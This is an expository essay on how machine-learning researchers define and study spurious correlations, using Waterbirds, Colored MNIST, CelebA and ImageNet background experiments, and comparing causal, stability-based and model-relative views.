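In their survey, Ye and colleagues define a spurious correlation as the association between a label y and a spurious attribute a, where a is "non-predictive" of y. Taken literally, the definition contradicts itself, since an attribute associated with the label helps to predict it. In Waterbirds, for example, the background predicts the label for 95% of the training pictures. They also call the attribute a "predictive feature" when they discuss standard training.

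The definition would be both too broad and too narrow if it meant only that the attribute does not determine the label. There is some support for this reading, because the definition also refers to a one-to-many mapping and the survey's example is an attribute that occurs with two classes. But the reading would include a blurred bill, which does not determine the label either, and exclude the version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has its usual background.

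The definition becomes coherent if "non-predictive" refers to the data people will use the classifier on. The survey's abstract supports this reading, as it describes the correlations as spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. In the Waterbirds test set, 22.2% of the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the background is non-predictive there.

Even so, the word is too strong. In the Colored MNIST test environment, reversing the colour rule still predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. A correlation that falls from 95% to 70% can also mislead a classifier, even though the attribute still carries information. "Unstably predictive" would fit all three cases.

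### Stable across which environments?

The main weakness of the stability view is that developers can observe only some environments. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls IRM doubly underspecified because training data cover only some environments and include finitely many examples from each. If every photographer in the training data worked on similar coasts, water could predict waterbirds equally well in every observed environment and would look as stable as webbed feet. The chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs are a realistic example of this problem.

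The opposite mistake is also possible, since training for invariance across seasons could discard a ptarmigan's white winter plumage, which belongs to the bird.

No method can tell from pooled data alone which cue is stable. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves this for graph data, and Colored MNIST can illustrate it. When its two training environments are pooled, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%. The pooled data would be exactly the same if colour were right 85% of the time in both environments and shape were right 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Colour is the unstable cue in the first case and shape in the second, so any method that receives only the pooled data must fail in one of them.

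Methods that infer environments therefore need an extra assumption. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) assumes that a network trained in the standard way tends to rely on spurious features, and uses such a network to find a split of the data. Creager reports that this method beats IRM on the original Colored MNIST without knowing the environments, but fails when label noise is low and shape is the better cue.

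A defender of the stability view can reply that a correlation is stable or unstable only relative to a range of uses, which developers should state. If a classifier will only ever sort pictures from one offshore camera, the water behind the birds is harmless. If an X-ray network will serve emergency departments, its test data should include patients who do not yet have a drain. The drain would then correctly appear unstable. The defender would therefore blame the developers' choice of patients rather than the definition.

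The reply works when developers know where people will use the classifier and can collect data there. Otherwise, they need a reason to believe that what is stable across their environments will also be stable in new ones. Kamath and colleagues show that smooth variation between environments is not enough in general. For a more restricted family, in which the probabilities in any small range of environments determine the probabilities in all the others, almost any two training environments are enough for exact IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models without assuming a causal graph, but it can require many environments, such as about 100 for inputs with 100 dimensions and a representation of rank 10.

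Neither guarantee specifies which new environments a developer should expect. Arjovsky and colleagues define the full set using a causal model, and include every intervention on it that leaves the expected label unchanged given its direct causes. A developer can check stability across known datasets without a causal graph, but extending the claim to environments nobody has sampled requires an assumption about how the data arise.

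## Spurious as what the network learns in place of the object

On the causal and stability views, whether an attribute is spurious does not depend on the trained network. The water in Waterbirds is therefore spurious even for a network that recognises every bird by its bill. But the water causes no errors in that network, so its developer has nothing to fix. On a third, model-relative view, a correlated attribute does harm only if the trained network uses it.

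The best argument for this view is that in any collection of photographs, many attributes are correlated with the label to some degree, including the height of the camera, the shape of the clouds and the size of the file. Most such correlations never affect a prediction, and developers cannot remove them all. The other two views give reasons not to rely on the water background, but they don't explain why a network would learn it when the bird's bill is in the same picture.

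### Definitions that depend on the network

Lynch and colleagues give a definition of this kind in their paper on Spawrious, a dataset of generated dog pictures. They call a feature spurious if it often occurs with a class but neither causes it nor results from it, and the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. They add that people use context too, so a spurious feature is not always harmful. It becomes harmful when it can trigger the prediction with no object in the picture, for example if a classifier answers "corgi" for an empty snowfield.

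This test for harm is hard to apply to Waterbirds, because a network with only two possible answers has to label a picture of an empty lake as either a waterbird or a landbird. Spawrious doesn't apply the test either. Its test pictures are meant to show a dog on a background that was paired with another breed in training, so they measure whether the background overrides the dog in the network's prediction.

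Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, separate harmful spurious features from benign ones. They call a feature s spurious if it is correlated with the label in training but not in testing, which is the stability view. Whether it does harm then depends on the model M. Let Ψ_M(X, y) be the difficulty, for M, of predicting the label y from the input X in the training data. The feature is harmful for M if and only if

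$$\Psi_M(X, y) \;<\; \Psi_M(X, y \mid do(s))$$

Here do(s) means intervening on s to break its correlation with the label. A feature is therefore harmful if breaking this correlation would make the task harder for M.

One of their measures of difficulty is *prediction depth*. At each layer of a network, a simple classifier labels the picture by comparing it with the training pictures most similar to it at that layer. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label stops changing. For pictures with an obvious cue, that happens in the first few layers.

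Murali and colleagues tested the idea on "domino" pictures, which place one small image above another. The bottom image was the core feature and the top image was the spurious one. In training, each predicted the label perfectly. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and then blanked out the top image to see whether the network had learned the bottom one. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths.

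| Spurious image (top) | Core image (bottom) | Accuracy with the top blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese character, with a white patch for one class (1.1) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 68.8% |

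When the spurious image was harder than the core image, the network learned the core image and lost almost no accuracy. When the spurious image was easier, accuracy fell to about chance in two of three cases. In the third, accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points across runs. All six networks scored at least 98.9% on ordinary held-out pictures, so a normal test could not have shown the difference between them.

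In these pictures the core image alone gives a nearly perfect score, so a harder cue adds nothing. Real core features are often less reliable. In the earlier example, adding the background to the bird cut the loss from 0.33 to 0.12. If the loss measures difficulty, the background counts as harmful under the formula even if it is no easier to learn than the bird. The explanation therefore has to include how much information each feature carries as well as how easy it is to learn.

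### A simulation with core and spurious features

Sagawa and colleagues isolated the second part in their 2020 paper on model size. They generated artificial examples in which the label y and the attribute a are each either 1 or −1. Every example has d core features, drawn around y, and d spurious features, drawn around a:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I_d), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} I_d)$$

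Each feature is thus a noisy copy of y or a, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Two quantities describe the training data. The *majority fraction* p_maj is the share of examples in which a equals y. The *spurious-core information ratio* compares the noise in the two sets of features:

$$r_{s:c} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

A high ratio means that the spurious features reveal a more clearly than the core features reveal y. Both sets of features have the same form, so neither is harder to learn for any other reason.

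The main simulation had 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority, with d = 100, σ²_core = 100 and σ²_spu = 1. The average of the 100 core features is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its sign matches y 84% of the time. The sign of the average of the spurious features almost always matches the spurious attribute a, which matches y in 90% of the training examples. As with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the spurious cue is more accurate than the core features on the training data as a whole, but it is always wrong on the minority.

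Sagawa and colleagues trained a logistic regression on random combinations of the features and varied its size by changing the number of combinations. They gave each group the same total weight in training. The lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, came from a small model that could not fit all its training examples. For very large models, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, worse than guessing, even though their average error was lower than the small models'.

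The large models classified every training example correctly, but did very well on new majority examples and badly on new minority ones. Removing the spurious signal or making the groups equal in size ended the disadvantage of large models, and a large model then achieved the best worst-group error. Large models did worse than small ones only when the majority fraction and the information ratio were both high enough.

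The Waterbirds result reported earlier, 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best large one, follows the same pattern. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained whole networks of different widths. The narrowest had a worst-group error of 12.4% on its training pictures and 25.6% on the test set. Networks wide enough to fit all the training pictures had a worst-group test error above 60%.

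### Why a large model memorises the exceptions

A small model cannot memorise many training examples. When the minority groups have extra weight, relying on the spurious feature would give it a high training loss, so it has to learn a rule that works for every group. A large model can fit any training set by memorising the examples its general rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise.

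In the simulation, a rule based on the spurious features leaves the 300 minority examples to memorise. A rule based on the core features leaves about 476, because it misclassifies 16% of the 3,000 examples. If the attribute matched the label in only half of the examples, the spurious rule would leave 1,500 and the core rule would still leave about 476. For Waterbirds, a rule based on the background leaves 240 birds to memorise, while a hypothetical network that recognises 90% of the birds would leave about 480. These counts are only a rough guide, because a model can combine spurious and core features.

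Sagawa and colleagues made the argument exact for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. When N is large, the noise in each example is almost unique to it. The model can therefore correct its answer on one example by putting weight on that example's noise, with almost no effect on the others. Among all the models that fit the training data with a fixed margin, training ends up with the one whose weights w have the smallest total size. For a high majority fraction and information ratio, they prove that

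$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are constants. The first bound holds for at least one model that ignores the core feature, and it grows with the number of minority examples, n_min. The second holds for every model that ignores the spurious feature, and it grows with the size of the whole training set, n. If the minority is small enough, the smallest weights belong to a model that uses the spurious feature. Its worst-group error is then at least two thirds, while a model with no noise features to memorise with can stay below one quarter. The theorem needs a minority of no more than one example in 2,001, which is far more extreme than the one in twenty of Waterbirds.

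The proof also explains why extra weight on the minority groups does so little for large models. Once a model can fit every example, this kind of training leads to the same solution with or without the weights. Discarding majority examples does change the solution, because a model that follows the core rule then has fewer errors to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on groups of equal size had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best network trained on all the data with weights.

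### Is a larger network always worse?

Sagawa and colleagues found the size effect in training that gives extra weight to minority groups. With standard training, worst-group error was high at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied standard training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, using several kinds of image and text network, with and without pretraining. Larger models never did worse on the worst group and sometimes did better, and on Waterbirds larger pretrained models consistently did better.

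The two findings are compatible, because a large network with standard training can improve on a small one and still perform poorly. But Pham and colleagues' results rule out the simple claim that size makes networks rely on the background. A larger pretrained network may also recognise birds more reliably, which corresponds to less noise in the simulation's core features. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a regression model with two groups. In that setting, extra size generally improved or stabilised performance on the minority, and discarding majority examples still provably helped large models.

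Memorisation has held up better than size as an explanation. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of model on two versions of an artificial dataset. In both, the attribute matched the label in 90% of the training examples, and they scaled up the spurious feature so that the model would learn it faster than the core feature. In one version, each example also had its own random features, which the model could use to memorise it.

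Without those random features, the model first learned the spurious feature and fitted the majority. It could then reduce its loss on the exceptions only by using the core feature, and it became accurate on both groups. When the random features were present, it memorised the exceptions instead, and its training loss fell to zero without it ever learning to rely on the core feature. Bayat and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation harms generalisation mainly when combined with memorisation.

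This result also weakens the idea that training favours solutions that memorise the fewest examples. The core feature was fully correlated with the label, so a rule based on it would have left little or nothing to memorise, yet the model memorised the minority anyway. A larger-scale feature needs a smaller weight and lowers the loss faster, which can matter more than how many exceptions it leaves.

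### Which feature a network learns first

Work since 2024 has looked more closely at the order in which networks learn features. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used parity functions, which depend on whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is odd or even. Parity over more inputs is harder to learn, so they could set the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately. Networks learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay.

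The delay arises because a network that already classifies the majority has little loss left to reduce there. Let q be the share of training examples in which the two features agree. Once part of the network makes the best possible use of the spurious feature, the gradient that drives learning of the core feature shrinks by the factor

$$4q(1-q)$$

With q = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the factor is 0.19, so the network at first learns the core feature at about a fifth of the normal speed. Given unlimited new examples, the networks still learned the core feature fully, even at q = 0.99, but with limited data the delay led to worse results.

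They found that separate sets of neurons handled the core and spurious features, and that when the correlation was strong, the spurious set remained after the network had learned the core feature. This helps explain why retraining only the last layer on balanced data often works, since it can reduce the weight given to the spurious neurons. However, the network did not always learn one feature before the other. Some methods, including Just Train Twice, look for minority examples among the errors of a briefly trained network. When the two features were similarly difficult to learn, these methods did not reliably identify those examples.

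*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves part of this picture for a two-layer network with ordinary training. The label depends on whether two inputs are equal, so neither predicts it alone, while a third input usually matches the label by itself. At first the network's weights on the pair and on the third input both grow exponentially, but the third input has a head start that increases with the number of inputs. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, it almost stops learning the true rule. After enough steps to learn the rule if the third input were absent, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority.

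The proof covers only an extreme case in which the minority share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified analysis of one neuron. When the minority was large enough, the weight on the third input rose and then fell, and some neurons learned the true rule. The network still retained the spurious cue, as in the parity experiments.

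A simpler analysis gives a condition for which feature comes first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters and shows that it learns the spurious feature faster early in training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Here β^s and β^c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α measures how often the spurious feature matches the label. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core one. At α = 0.5, no strength is enough, because the spurious feature is then uncorrelated with the label.

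Researchers often describe this as a bias of networks toward simple features. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, warns that the bias may instead be toward patterns that are unusually frequent in the training data, and that frequent patterns in nature may happen to be simple. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations with artificial data, but not with natural photographs of birds on water, because artificial data lets them set frequency and complexity independently, as Qiu and colleagues did.

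### How the amount of data changes the answer

The amount of training data also affects which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts: the bits L(p) needed to describe a model p, and the extra bits D(p) that each label costs because the model's predictions are imperfect. For N examples, the best model minimises

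$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

A model based on the background is short but makes more errors, and a model based on the bird is longer but makes fewer. The bird model gives the shorter total once

$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{bird}}) - L(p_{\text{background}})}{D(p_{\text{background}}) - D(p_{\text{bird}})}$$

Suppose the bird model takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the background model but saves 0.2 bits per picture. The two models then need the same total number of bits at 10,000 pictures, and the background model needs fewer on a smaller training set.

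Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on coloured handwritten digits with a small watermark at the edge. In one set of experiments, networks trained on little data relied on colour, and networks trained on more data relied on shape. In another, the watermark was the best predictor but came in many patterns, and networks moved from shape to the watermark as the training data grew. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. More data can thus move a network away from one spurious attribute and later towards another. Pretraining should make the useful features shorter to describe, so that a network adopts them with less data.

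The theory compares models that each use a single kind of feature, whereas the trained networks moved gradually from one kind to the other. In the first case, it also assumes that the robust feature is the better predictor. If the background predicts the training labels better than anything the network can extract from the bird, as in the earlier example, more pictures of the same kind would not make the network switch to using the bird.

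### The same background for two networks

If "spurious" means "used by the network", the same attribute can be spurious for one network and not for another. Murali and colleagues accept this and give an example with handwritten digits, in which every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A network that processes small patches of the image separately and combines them without regard to position cannot use the white patch. An ordinary network that uses position learns it and fails when the patch moves. In the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, the models were of the same kind, and only their size determined whether they relied mainly on the core or the spurious features.

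A critic can object that this definition makes the word "spurious" useless before training. Building Waterbirds required choosing which attribute to pair with the labels before any network had been trained on it, and group DRO needs its groups from the start. Whether an attribute counts as spurious could also change whenever a developer added data or trained for longer. The meaning of "uses" is also unclear, since the parity networks kept neurons for the spurious feature after they had learned to classify correctly without it.

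A more basic problem is that whether a network uses a feature cannot distinguish the water from the bill, because even a good network uses the bill. Both definitions therefore add conditions taken from the other views. Murali and colleagues require that the correlation be absent in testing, and Lynch and colleagues require that the feature neither cause the class nor result from it. Under the latter condition, as under the causal view, the background of wild ducks would not count as spurious, because their species affects it.

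A defender of the model-relative view can reply that the causal or stability view can determine before training whether an attribute is a candidate for concern, since that depends on the data and the intended use. Whether the attribute does harm, however, depends on the trained network, so a verdict that changes between networks is useful information. A developer choosing between two networks needs to know if only one of them uses the water background to classify images. This reply is convincing, but it makes the model-relative view an addition to the causal and stability views, not a replacement.

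Developers can measure this harm in a given network. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. Many of the patients already had a chest drain when they were X-rayed. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the patients with collapsed lungs had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. The two groups with collapsed lungs may also have differed in other ways, but heatmaps showed that the network's early layers responded to drains.

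They also propose a warning sign that doesn't require anyone to name the attribute in advance. In their experiments, networks that relied on an easy spurious cue settled many of their predictions in the first few layers, and this was visible within two passes through the training data. This pattern is suspicious if radiologists find the task difficult. But an easy core feature would produce it too, so someone still has to look at what those layers respond to and decide whether it belongs to the object.

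## Whether a classifier should ignore the background

The three views of spuriousness lead to different advice about a gull photographed over the sea. On the causal view, a classifier should ignore the sea, because the sea does not make the bird a waterbird. On the stability view, it may use the sea wherever seas and waterbirds reliably occur together. On the model-relative view, developers should check whether relying on the sea does harm, and leave the classifier unchanged if it doesn't.

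### Non-causal and non-robust

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two meanings of "spurious". A correlation can be non-causal, or it can be non-robust, meaning that it fails in other data. Eisenstein credits the distinction to *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022). Both papers are about text. In one of Eisenstein's examples, reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both appear more often in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

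The same distinction applies to a mallard on a pond. The correlation between ponds and waterbirds is non-causal, but whether it is robust depends on where the photographs are taken. It might hold for decades at a wetland reserve and fail in a city park, where mallards walk on the lawns and crows drink from the pond. A feature of the bird itself can also be non-robust, such as the ptarmigan's white plumage, which it has only in winter.

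Eisenstein describes an argument that connects the two meanings. Complex systems usually consist of separate parts, and a new setting tends to change only a few of them. For example, the share of mallards photographed on water is more likely to change than what a mallard looks like. If so, there is reason to distrust a non-causal correlation even before anyone has seen it fail. But the argument doesn't include an estimate of how much the correlation will weaken, so a developer can't use it to decide whether the background is still worth using.

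Statistics on single features cannot settle this either. If reviewers use "wasn't" equally often in praise and in complaints, the word alone does not predict whether a review is positive, but adding it to a sentence can reverse the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness usefully without knowledge of the subject.

### What the water is worth as evidence

Suppose a classifier receives a blurred picture of a bird on water. The bird's shape is twice as common among landbirds as among waterbirds, so it favours landbird by 2 to 1. Bayes' rule combines this with the Waterbirds training counts. The odds of a waterbird are the odds before looking at the picture, multiplied by one factor for the shape and one for the water:

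$$\frac{1113}{3682} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1057/1113}{184/3682} = 0.302 \times 0.5 \times 19.0 = 2.87$$

Odds of 2.87 to 1 correspond to a probability of 74%. Without the last factor, the odds are 0.151 to 1, or 13%. The water therefore changes the best answer from landbird to waterbird.

Multiplying the factors assumes that shape and background are independent within each class. This is reasonable for Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues chose the type of background based on the label rather than the bird's shape. It is less safe for natural photographs, because water can hide a bird's legs and so change its visible shape.

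Both probabilities are correct, but they describe different groups of birds. In data like the training set, 74% of birds of this shape that appear on water are waterbirds. If somebody moved every bird of this shape onto water, 13% of them would be waterbirds. In the Waterbirds test set, where the background carries no information about the label, 12% of birds of this shape are waterbirds on either background, so a classifier that still estimated 74% for those on water would be far too high.

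The next table compares two classifiers on birds of this shape as the usual pairing of bird and background becomes less common, while the mix of birds stays the same as in training. One classifier follows the background, predicting whichever label was more common in training for birds of this shape on that background. The other ignores the background and always predicts "landbird".

| Birds on their usual background | Chance of a waterbird, given water | Accuracy when following the background | Accuracy when ignoring it |
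|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 95% | 87% |
| 90% | 58% | 90% | 87% |
| 80% | 38% | 80% | 87% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 87% |

Following the background gives higher accuracy when more than 87% of these birds are on their usual background. It gains 8 points in the first row but loses 37 in the last. However, a classifier that ignores the background gets every waterbird of this shape wrong.

The background matters much less when the bird is easy to see. If the shape favoured landbird by 100 to 1, a water background would raise the chance of a waterbird from 0.3% to 5%, but the answer would still be "landbird". A water background changes the answer only if the evidence from the shape is between 5.7 to 1 for landbird and 3.3 to 1 for waterbird.

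Schwartz and Stanovsky defend this use of context in language. A model asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was, with no other information, should have answered "Joe Biden", even though the right answer would differ for a question about 2019 or about a television series. They argue that removing all such correlations from the training data would also remove knowledge that people use when information is missing. They also recommend that models abstain or ask for clarification when the context is insufficient, which fits poorly with always giving the most likely answer. For the blurred bird, abstaining would avoid a guess based mainly on the lake.

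### Removing a feature that adds no information

The water helps with the blurred bird because the shape leaves the answer open. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, asked whether removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the label completely. They studied linear regression without noise. Each example has a list of core features z, and both the label y and the spurious feature s are weighted sums of them:

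$$y = \theta^{\star\top} z, \qquad s = \beta^{\star\top} z$$

In this setting, the spurious feature s contains no information that the core features z lack. There are fewer training examples than core features, so many models fit the training data perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest weights. The core model uses only z, while the full model uses z and s.

In the simplest case, the true label is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature s is z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its label is 2 and s = 1. The core model, which doesn't use s, fits this example with a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. The full model, which also uses s, puts a weight of 1 on both z₁ and s, because this fits the example with a smaller sum of squared weights (1² + 1² < 2²). Since s includes αz₂, the full model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α. The correct weight is 2, so the full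 model is closer to the truth than the core model if α is between 0 and 4.

Their main theorem gives the exact condition for any number of features. Let y_u and s_u be the parts of the label and the spurious feature that depend on directions of z missing from the training data, as z₂ was in the example. If the full model gives s a weight of w, then using s changes the expected squared error on a test group by

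$$w^2\,\mathbb{E}[s_u^2] \;-\; 2w\,\mathbb{E}[s_u\, y_u]$$

Removing s raises the error whenever this expression is negative, which happens when the spurious feature and the label are related in the missing directions in much the same way as in the training data. Both averages depend on the test group, so the same feature can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang also prove that removing s can raise the error even when the data are balanced, with y and s independent in both training and testing.

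If s is changed at test time to the worst value within a fixed range for each example, the core model always has the lower error.

They then trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled photographs from CelebA. The task was to tell whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings.

| Person in the photograph | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
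|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by only one point, but accuracy fell by 10.9 points for people with both lipstick and earrings and rose by 25.8 points for those with only earrings. A developer would accept this change if they cared about the worst group, but not if they cared only about the average.

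These networks received the earrings feature as a separate input. Removing that input did not remove the earrings from the photographs, so the core network could still use them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a network ignored the whole background. The training set was also small, and in a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training data grew.

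Removing one spurious input can make a network rely more on another. Dropping hair colour made the network more sensitive to earrings, and accuracy for people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Khani and Liang also recovered most of the lost accuracy without the earrings input. They used the full model to label 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a core model on those labels together with the original 1,000. This model reached 83.2% accuracy overall and 58.7% for people with only earrings. With enough unlabelled pictures, a developer may not have to choose between average accuracy and accuracy for the worst group.

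### Why the best model on familiar data uses the background

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) link a model's reliance on a spurious feature directly to its test loss. To measure this reliance for a picture of a boat on a blue background, they keep the background and replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck. They then compute the covariance C between the model's output for the new picture and the label of the original. C is zero if the model ignores the background.

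The analysis uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The label depends only on the object, plus some noise. With no penalty and enough training data, C is zero on average. But a moderate penalty lowers the test loss, because it makes the model less sensitive to noise in the training labels. It also shifts some weight from the object to the correlated background.

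Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ that minimizes test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. The model that predicts best on data like its training data therefore relies partly on the background, even though the background has no effect on the label. The proof assumes that there are many more training examples than features, and that the core features are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance.

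The advantage disappears when objects and backgrounds vary independently. If the outputs and the true labels both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected squared error in that case is at least

$$2 - 2\sqrt{1 - C^2}$$

With C = 0.6, for example, the error cannot be below 0.4.

In experiments with photographs of boats and trucks, backgrounds that were easier to learn made linear regression and a random-features model rely more on the background, and also lowered their test loss. Bombari and Mondelli extend part of the theory to the random-features model. Small neural networks relied on the spurious feature even with almost no penalty. A possible explanation from the theory is that very large random-features models behave like ridge regression with a positive penalty even when the developer sets none.

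### What backgrounds contribute in photographs

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) is the classic study of how backgrounds affect the classification of ordinary photographs. The researchers sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and made versions with the object or the background removed or replaced. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

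A ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the objects were pasted onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, and to 76.3% when the backgrounds came from random classes. The 6-point difference between the last two figures measures the effect of the background's class. The larger drop, from 96.2% to 82.3%, comes from the cutting and pasting and the loss of the original scene.

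Xiao and colleagues report that networks trained on the nine classes needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures. A picture counted if the network classified the original correctly but misclassified the same object when it was pasted onto a random background. The new background can mislead the network, and pasting can damage the object's outline, so the figure probably overestimates how many objects were unrecognisable on their own.

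Xiao and colleagues found that training a network on images with random backgrounds made it 17.3 points more accurate on such images but less accurate on the originals. This supports using the background when its usual link with the object holds. But across the networks they compared, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to handle changed backgrounds better. They therefore suggest that ignoring the background need not lower benchmark accuracy.

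Newer networks still use the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Putting the object on a plain or noisy background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. With the object removed, six representative models predicted its class correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects onto backgrounds taken from more and more dissimilar classes. Accuracy fell in every model, by 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar pairs. The effect of a background therefore varies by degree, which an experiment with only matching and clashing backgrounds can't show. Natural scenes caused most of the decline. For some backgrounds, more often scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose with dissimilarity. The result depends on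 the measure of similarity. They took theirs from image classifiers, and distances based on word meanings gave different curves.

How much the background reveals about the label also varies between datasets. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested networks on mostly background patches from eight agricultural datasets. Accuracy was lower than on the full pictures for all eight, but the size of the drop varied considerably. A figure measured on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to how much the background reveals in pictures of weeds or diseased leaves.

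### Using the background only when it helps

Developers can let a classifier use some background features and not others. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) takes an approach close to the model-relative view by looking for harmful spurious features in ImageNet networks. It tests a feature on real pictures that contain the feature but not the object. Its correction, SpuFix, reduces a network's dependence on these features without retraining and has a negligible effect on test accuracy. Because test accuracy is an average, it could still hide large changes on rare pictures.

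Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against treating frequent pairings of object and background as generally spurious and harmful. In their example, the background helps to identify a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. In their method, RCOR, a detector finds regions that may contain an object and gives each a score. A classifier then labels both the cropped regions and the full image, and RCOR chooses between these labels by comparing the classifier's confidence, weighted by the detector's scores.

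In one example from Janouskova and colleagues, the crop of a car picture was classified as "plug" with 46% confidence and the full picture as "car" with 80%, so the method answered "car". In another, the crop of an apple picture was classified as "apple" with 99% confidence and the full picture as "tennis ball" with 89%, so the method answered "apple". They report that the method performs close to the better of the two classifiers across a wide range of datasets, and often outperforms it.

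This approach suits the stability view well, since the background has the most influence when the object is unclear. But a confident answer can still be wrong. If the crop is too blurred for a confident answer and the full picture has a misleading background, the method will classify the image by its background.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation undesirable

Bell and Wang studied how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They kept papers with at least one citation and a free PDF, which left 713. From a random sample of 200, they selected 49 relevant papers and added 16 that those papers often cited. Both researchers read these 65 papers and agreed on a set of categories. They then applied the categories to the 222 relevant papers among the remaining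 513, which brought the total to 287.

| Ground | What a model should use | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Correlations that hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | Correlations relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Correlations that a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

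A paper could appear under more than one ground. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition, although non-causality is the standard meaning of "spurious" in statistics. The search terms would miss papers that discuss the same problem only under names such as "dataset bias", and assigning papers to categories takes judgement. But the causal share is so low that it would still be small after correcting for moderate errors.

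The four grounds lead to different conclusions about whether a classifier should ignore the water behind a bird. On grounds of relevance, it should, because the water is not part of the bird. Bell and Wang object that relevance depends on the available labels. They discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding a tench, a kind of fish. "Tench" is the only correct label, so the angler counts as background, although the photographer probably cared about both.

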